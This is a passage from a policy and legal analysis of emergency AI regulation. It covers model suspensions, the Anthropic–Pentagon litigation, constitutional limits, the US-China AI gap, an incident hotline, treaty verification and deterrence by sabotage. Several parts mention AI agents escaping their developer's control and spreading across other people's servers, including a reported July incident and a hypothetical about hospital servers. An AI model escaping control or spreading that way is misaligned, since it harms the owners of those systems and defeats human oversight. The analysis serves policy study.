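Two later cases are closer to the suspension of a model. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger. The law gave inspectors fairly objective standards and required an answer within five days if the operator asked for relief. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards, because he could otherwise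 have served all 15 days before anyone ruled on his case. A 14-day suspension of a model would have the same defect if the hearing came on day 20.

A rough calculation helps to show when suspending a model before a hearing is reasonable under the *Mathews* test, although judges do not put numbers into it. Suppose again that a suspension costs $200 million a day and halves the risk of the $500 billion botnet. Suspending the model at once, rather than after a three-day hearing, costs an extra $600 million. That is worthwhile if the chance of the botnet in those three days is above 0.24 percent. A 24 percent risk spread evenly over a year gives about 0.2 percent for any three days, so a general forecast would not quite justify skipping the hearing. If thousands of agents were already active on other people's servers, the chance would be well above 0.24 percent, and skipping the hearing would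 be justified.

California's officials want the state to be able to order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency". The Governor's summary includes no requirement for a judge's prior approval, and waiting for approval would delay the shutdown, so the state would presumably act before a judge reviewed the order. That should be constitutional in a real emergency, but the eventual law would need to guarantee a hearing within days and define an emergency more narrowly than the announcement does.

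Under *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the government can impose a general moratorium without giving each company a hearing, because due process does not require individual hearings on general rules. Companies are expected to protect their interests through the political process instead, and frontier developers are better at lobbying than most.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

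The 2026 litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how differently judges can view the same developer when the government invokes national security. Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, to the military under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

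The Pentagon then formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and a response would have mattered. The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but Anthropic gave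 undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so Lin did not consider the risk of an unsafe future version urgent.

Lin also found that the government's stated reasons looked like a pretext. An official wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

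However, Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim because Lin held that it had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using a product. A developer will usually do better challenging the agency's decision than the president's power.

In Washington, Anthropic lost by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, whatever the motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. On speech, it found that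 the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that Congress meant deception, not a supplier's open refusal. She also warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between giving in and receiving the label.

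The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines the risk more narrowly. The courts disagreed mainly about urgency and motive. Lin looked for evidence that the Pentagon had to hurry and found none, while the majority largely accepted the Pentagon's claim that it did. This suggests that under an emergency AI law, a broad definition of the danger may do more than good evidence to help an order survive in court, which is a reason for Congress to define the danger narrowly.

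Neither case is finished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The label under the 2018 law stays in place. Lin blocked the other label, and the government's appeal against her earlier, temporary order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Congress may also step in, as a defence spending bill in July contained language that would stop the Pentagon from labelling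 an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

The litigation is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a shutdown order, because the government was acting as a customer. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, but it would not justify stopping Anthropic from selling Claude to a bank.

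At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is a black box in this sense, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. If opacity were enough to justify suspending a model, an official could suspend any of them.

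A short order can expire before a court rules on it. Lin first blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Washington court took four weeks to refuse similar relief. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A 14-day suspension would have expired before either ruling, unless a judge had granted a temporary restraining order within days. A developer's best protection against a short order may be a quick hearing inside the agency.

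Congress could also try to bar courts from reviewing such orders. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), judges would still hear constitutional claims unless Congress had clearly ruled them out, according to an analysis in Lawfare. A developer could then argue that it was given no hearing, but perhaps not that the official had misjudged the model.

### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A rule that merely limits how owners use their property can count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), judges consider the economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

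The closest precedent for a moratorium is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a land-use case. A planning agency had stopped most construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. Landowners argued that a total ban, even a temporary one, was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and applied the *Penn Central* factors instead, but it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

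A two-year AI moratorium would be shorter than the Tahoe moratorium, but chips, unlike land, lose value as they age. If a chip is useful for five years, a two-year ban on its main use covers 40 percent of its life. But developers could still use their chips to serve customers with existing models, whereas the Tahoe owners could hardly build at all. Developers have also invested knowing that regulation might come, and some have asked for it. A court would probably side with the government, though less confidently than in the Tahoe case.

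Even if a developer won a takings claim over a moratorium, a court would normally award it money rather than permission to train, so the claim could make the moratorium expensive without making it unlawful. Leaving a $1 billion-a-month training cluster completely idle for two years would cost $24 billion, although a court would award much less if the company had used the chips for other work. A 14-day suspension is too short to support much of a claim.

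A testing duty could cause a different problem, because it may give the regulator access to developers' trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property, and that the government could owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential. A regulator that receives details of training methods should therefore promise only as much confidentiality as it can maintain.

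No court appears to have decided whether requiring a company to host embedded evaluators is a taking of its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking, but it made an exception for health and safety inspections that come with a permit. An evaluator who works in a company's office all year goes well beyond an ordinary inspection. Congress could strengthen its position by making access a condition of a licence to train frontier models.

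### Speech

Developers publish code, and their models write text, so a developer could claim that restricting either restricts speech. The main cases began with the controls on encryption software. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Bernstein* that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

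*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to the government. A website had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but upheld an order to take it down because the order targeted what the program did. Such a restriction must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than necessary.

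No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Weights look even more functional than the DVD program in *Corley*, because nobody can learn an opinion by reading a trillion numbers. A researcher who published weights alongside a paper would have a better claim to speech protection than a company that kept them on its own servers. A limit on training compute should pass the *Corley* test, because it applies regardless of what the model would later write. A law that banned models for giving politically biased answers would face much stricter review.

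It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that simply respond to what users do.

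Even if a model's output is speech, the government may be able to restrict the model for other reasons. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would close an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that Congress was concerned about China's access to personal data, and they gave weight to the government's predictions about what China might do. The case is probably the best free-speech precedent for acting on a risk before it has been demonstrated.

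A developer has a stronger argument against some reporting duties, because the First Amendment also limits forced speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its product. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies report on the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court objected that it made companies give opinions about other people's speech.

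California's SB 53 also requires developers to give opinions, because they must assess catastrophic risks. Those risks involve weapons, hacking and loss of control rather than lawful material that someone might read, so the law should survive a challenge. Legislators would still reduce the legal risk if they required test results and incident records and left the interpretation to the regulator. In December 2025, xAI raised both the speech and the trade-secret objections in a lawsuit against a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

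### States and the federal government

Congress can override state AI laws, but the president cannot do it alone. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order did not cancel any state law. Congress has so far been reluctant to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

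The federal proposals of late 2026 still differ on whether to override state laws. Until Congress passes a law that overrides them, California can keep enforcing SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act can take effect as planned.

A federal law can also override a state law without saying so, if a company cannot obey both or if the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a claim under local law that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. If Congress entitled developers to release any model that passed a federal test, California probably could not ban that model. A state deadline for reporting incidents that was shorter than the federal one would not conflict in the same way.

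Developers reasonably object to obeying 50 different testing regimes. But if Congress overrode the state rules before the federal rules took effect, no binding rules would apply in the meantime, possibly during the months that Amodei is worried about. Congress could avoid this by overriding each state duty only when the federal duty that replaces it begins.

Without a federal law, the main limit on states is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops them from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade with other states. It gives companies limited protection. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pigs lived elsewhere. A law requiring tests of AI models sold in California looks easier to defend than the pork ban.

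An order to switch off servers in Texas that serve only Texans would be much harder to defend. Drafters can reduce the legal risk by narrowing a law's reach. *AI Worker Protection*, a proposed California ballot measure, covers frontier AI work done in California and systems used by Californians, and excludes activity elsewhere that has no material connection to the state. Within those limits, a new commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. A state moratorium drafted this way might well be lawful, but developers could avoid much of it by training in another state.

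### Proportionality in Europe

European judges address the same concerns through a single test, proportionality. They ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether its burden is excessive compared with the benefit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business but permits proportionate limits on both.

This test applies to legislation too. Congress would have to do little to justify a two-year moratorium in court, but the EU's legislature would have to show that a milder rule, such as compulsory containment tests, would not have been enough. In practice, European judges strike down legislation on complex technical questions only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

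The precautionary principle makes it easier for governments to act before a risk has been demonstrated. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although its own scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that officials can act before a risk is fully proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they must first have a scientific assessment. They may depart from their advisers' conclusions if they explain why and have comparable evidence.

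By that standard, the July attack would help to show that the botnet is more than a hypothetical risk, even though many security professionals doubt Amodei's forecast. Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, officials should also review precautionary measures as the science develops, so a moratorium with a fixed review date would be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

When the Commission acts against a single model, the AI Act applies the hearing rights in the EU's product safety rules. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond beforehand, which is as long as the two-week suspension itself. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The US Supreme Court similarly held that Chicago could seize allegedly spoiled poultry without first giving the owner a hearing.

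## Action across borders

A US moratorium could survive every court challenge and still not bind a Chinese company that trains its models in China. It also could not recall weights that a foreign developer has already published. On 27 July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire calls K3 the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model.

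AI work can also move to another country. Congress can forbid an American company from training models abroad through a subsidiary, but it has much less power over researchers who resign and join a foreign start-up. Governments have some influence beyond their borders, since the EU can set conditions for selling in Europe and the United States controls exports of the chips most developers want. Neither power gives a government information about what a foreign laboratory is doing with a model it keeps to itself.

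### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag depend heavily on what people measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent. These percentages do not convert into months, and they tend to shrink near the top of a benchmark, where the leader has little left to gain.

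The gap in hacking ability was much wider. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, partly with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The hacking score is more relevant to the botnet risk than Moonshot's claim that K3 is comparable to the best American models.

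A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Estimates based on public models leave out the stronger models that American companies have kept internal, and Chinese companies may have unreleased ones too.

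### How long a pause could last

Suppose the American lead is G months, meaning that Chinese models today match American models from G months ago. Let u be the speed of American developers during a slowdown and c the speed of Chinese ones, both as a fraction of the usual American pace. The lead then disappears after G ÷ (c − u) months.

| What happens | Four-month lead lasts | Nine-month lead lasts |
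|---|---|---|
| Americans stop, Chinese continue at the usual pace | 4 months | 9 months |
| Americans go at half speed, Chinese at the usual pace | 8 months | 18 months |
| Americans stop, and copying lets the Chinese go 1.5 times as fast | 2.7 months | 6 months |
| Americans go at half speed, and copying lets the Chinese go 1.5 times as fast | 4 months | 9 months |
| A thief takes the newest American weights | No time | No time |

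Going at half speed makes the lead last longer than stopping would, but gains no more time for safety work. In 18 months at half speed, American developers make nine months' worth of progress, so each new model arrives up to nine months late, as it would after a nine-month stop.

Anthropic's six-week delay fits easily within any of these leads unless someone steals the weights. The six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter is longer than a four-month lead. Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than even the nine-month estimate, so the United States could not take that much time on its own and stay ahead unless Chinese progress also slowed.

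### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can do this without a rival's weights by sending a very large number of questions to the rival's public model, sometimes through many accounts, and training on the replies.

A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on that scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between American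 and Chinese AI had narrowed. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Distillation is much better for catching up than for overtaking, because the copier learns mostly what the stronger model can already do. American companies that kept their newest models private during a pause would also leave rivals less to copy. The faster speed in the table would then last only until Chinese models matched the best American models sold to the public.

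Stolen weights are worse, since the thief gets the whole model and can continue training it. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and build a successor, so the two countries would not become equal immediately. But the victim would have lost the time it was counting on for the pause. A government relying on a lead therefore has to protect the weights before it slows development.

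### Would slowing down give China the lead?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a serious argument against a unilateral US halt of several years, but a weak one against a delay of a few weeks, because the American lead is longer than that on either estimate.

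The argument also depends on where the danger comes from. Stronger American models could help defend against an attacker who uses a Chinese model. But if an American company loses control of its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, being ahead of China does not protect anyone, and reaching the next level of capability sooner brings the danger closer. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could provide time for safety work without giving up the American lead, but this is possible only if the slowdown is short or China joins it.

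China might also slow down, though its government does not appear to have taken an official position on this. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said in September that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's statement is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible, and China's domestic policy has stressed rapid adoption, with a 2025 plan to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 percent of the relevant market by 2027. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. American officials who propose a joint slowdown will have to overcome that suspicion.

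### The incident hotline

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not include chip export controls (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi agreed to the system during Xi's state visit later that week. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, and China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The arrangement does not commit either country to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

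A hotline is most useful when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and begin taking over servers in Chinese hospitals. Chinese defenders would see a large intrusion from American addresses and might suspect the US government. Using the hotline, US officials could quickly tell them which company was responsible and which addresses to block.

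However, a government that had launched a deliberate attack might also call and claim it was an accident. The caller would need to send evidence the other side could check, such as the agents' logs and proof that engineers were shutting them down. The call also has to come early. In July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible, so Washington would have had nothing to report during most of the attack.

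By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either government could also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

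The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen five days earlier and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns weapons and would not have affected the July agents, which nobody had ordered to attack.

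### Shared tests and standards

Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

A common test would help the United States and China understand each other's warnings. If both used the same sealed network to test whether agents spread, a report that "the model spread in three of 200 runs" would mean the same thing in Beijing and Washington. Neither country would have to show the other its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

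Some tests are safer to share than others. A detailed hacking test could show a rival how to get more capability from its own models, and a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass. Methods for containing agents carry less of these risks, and each country benefits if the other's agents stay inside their test environments. Shared standards limit the speed of AI development only if each government requires its developers to meet them.

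### Export controls

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chinese companies had ordered few, he said, as they tried to develop their own. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on, but it exempts companies based in the United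 States. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

These controls could let American developers pause for longer without losing their lead. If the controls halved the speed of Chinese developers, a four-month lead would last eight months during a complete American stop. But they could backfire in the long run. Asia Times reports a consensus in China that more restrictions will push its companies towards self-sufficiency, and chips made entirely in China would be harder for Americans to count or withhold.

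Amodei wants the US to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China on AI safety. These aims conflict to some extent, because China has less reason to accept limits on its AI training if it expects the controls to continue anyway. The US could offer to relax some of the controls in return for inspections, but this would be a good bargain only if the inspections worked, since chips are difficult to take back once sold.

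Controls on models, such as the US order in June, are less effective, because they cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded.

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft does not slow what Chinese companies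 build at home. Because it treats open-source models leniently, releases like Kimi K3 could probably continue.

### Checking a treaty

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need to know that the other was complying. Inspectors could build up their knowledge in five steps.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry: makers record every advanced chip they sell, and owners report where it is | Large purchases and missing chips | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the registry began, output from a secret factory |
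| Data-centre inspection: inspectors count chips, install cameras and repeat some of the recorded work | Extra chips and false records at a known site | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Power and heat monitoring: inspectors use electricity records, meters and satellite images | Large undeclared sites and unexpected activity | Small sites, and which model is running |
| Network monitoring: equipment measures how much data passes between chips | Large pretraining runs, in which chips exchange data constantly | Reinforcement learning, which looks more like serving customers, and training methods that need less communication |
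| Reports by insiders: staff contact the inspectors in confidence | Secret projects, forged records and banned research | Projects whose few staff are loyal or afraid |

If the world had 20 million chips, each as powerful as an Nvidia H100, and the registry missed 1 percent of them, the 200,000 unregistered chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Running them in one place would require about 280 megawatts, which power monitoring should detect. Splitting them among many small sites would hide the electricity use but slow the training and require more people to keep the secret.

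Inspectors can detect large-scale false reporting by a data centre by repeating only part of its recorded work. If 300 of the records are false and inspectors choose 1 percent of all the records at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record. If only ten are false, the chance is about 10 percent. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find a big hidden training run than a small hidden experiment.

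The steps are not fully independent, because one government may control the power company, the customs office and the police. It could falsify several kinds of evidence at once, and it might imprison an employee who reported a secret state project. Satellites and foreign intelligence services are harder for it to control.

### A draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a new technical body would verify compliance. Existing AI services could continue. The main limits are:

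- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is banned, as is further training of an existing model with more than 10²³.
- Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations is allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a registered and monitored facility.
- Research that would make training much more efficient, or make the treaty harder to verify, is banned.

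Running at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to perform 10²⁴. A person with a few unregistered chips therefore could not easily reach the banned level.

The low cap would also give inspectors time to find a secret site before it built anything close to the frontier. A site with 1,000 H100s, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, could break the 10²⁴ limit in 29 days, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53.

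More efficient training would reduce that margin, so the draft restricts research. This restriction is the draft's weakest part because small experiments are hard to detect. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informants, and governments would have to forbid some scientists from pursuing or publishing ordinary computer science.

Scher and colleagues think the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they acknowledge that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist. AI progress in 2026 has since weakened it, and the hotline agreement is only a very small step toward the political will it needs. The treaty would also halt all frontier training, which both governments have strong commercial and military reasons to continue. A looser version could cap training near the present frontier, but a small secret site would then be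 more dangerous.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what such inspections can achieve. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and an international organisation inspects them. Many of the chemicals it covers, like AI chips, have ordinary commercial uses, so inspectors visit private companies and must protect their trade secrets. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

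The inspectors were less successful with weapons that nobody had declared. In September 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member appears to have ever done so, and accusing a powerful country is a political risk.

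An AI treaty would have one advantage over the chemical weapons treaty, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while many can make chemicals. But inspections would be harder, because someone could copy a model's weights to another country over the internet before the inspectors arrived, which is impossible with a stockpile of nerve agent. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for more than a decade. An AI treaty that took as long would come far too late for a danger that Amodei expects in 2027, although the two governments could agree on a temporary limit much sooner and improve the inspections later.

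### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the threat of mutual nuclear destruction. If one country seemed close to AI powerful enough to dominate the others or escape control, its rivals could respond in stages:

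1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. They sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run.
3. They openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres through computer networks.
4. They attack the data centres physically.

Knowing this, each country would hold back from the most dangerous projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have the means to do all this. To make the situation more stable, they propose that governments explain in advance what they would respond to, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

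An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a missile launch is visible and its meaning is clear, whereas a training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or a model capable of dangerous hacking. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still gave a wide range for how fast the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

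Sabotage may also fail to remove the danger. The target can restart from a backup, move the work underground and hide it better. Supporters can reply that the mere possibility of an attack may deter a government. That is plausible for projects run openly in large data centres. But fear of an attack also gives a government a reason to keep its project secret, which makes the next misjudgement more likely.

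Escalation could do more damage than the danger itself. Suppose sabotage had a 10 percent chance of starting a war that would cause $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost would be $1 trillion, twice the $500 billion loss from the botnet, so the attack would not be justified even if the botnet were certain to come. Sabotage could be justified only if the feared outcome were far worse, such as human extinction, and the attackers had good reason to think the sabotage would work.

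Milder coercion avoids much of this risk. Countries that had signed a treaty could refuse to sell chips to non-signatories or sanction their AI companies. These measures work more slowly, but governments can reverse them if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The draft by Scher and colleagues would go further and let members use force, as a last resort, against a project trying to build superintelligence, whether or not its country had signed.

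### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this to mean that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think a state may also act against an imminent attack, usually citing the *Caroline* affair.

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the response had to be proportionate.

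The *Caroline* test defines imminence much more strictly than US safety laws do. Bombing a data centre to stop a botnet that might appear in six to twelve months would clearly fail the test, because there would be plenty of time to deliberate and to try other means, such as a call on the hotline, sanctions or an offer of inspections.

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began operating, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Some governments have since argued for a looser test that lets a state act at its last good opportunity to stop an expected attack. Even this test would not cover a careless company that might lose control of its AI agents, because neither the company nor its government is planning an attack.

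If AI agents were already destroying a country's power grid and the country hosting them refused to stop them, the victim might claim self-defence. States disagree, however, about when self-defence allows force on the territory of a government that did not order the attack. Secretly hacking a training run to slow it down might not count as force, but it could still violate the host country's sovereignty.

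The Security Council can authorise sanctions or force earlier, because it needs to find only a "threat to the peace". This power suits a risk that has been judged imminent but not yet demonstrated. However, China and the United States can each veto its use, and most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.
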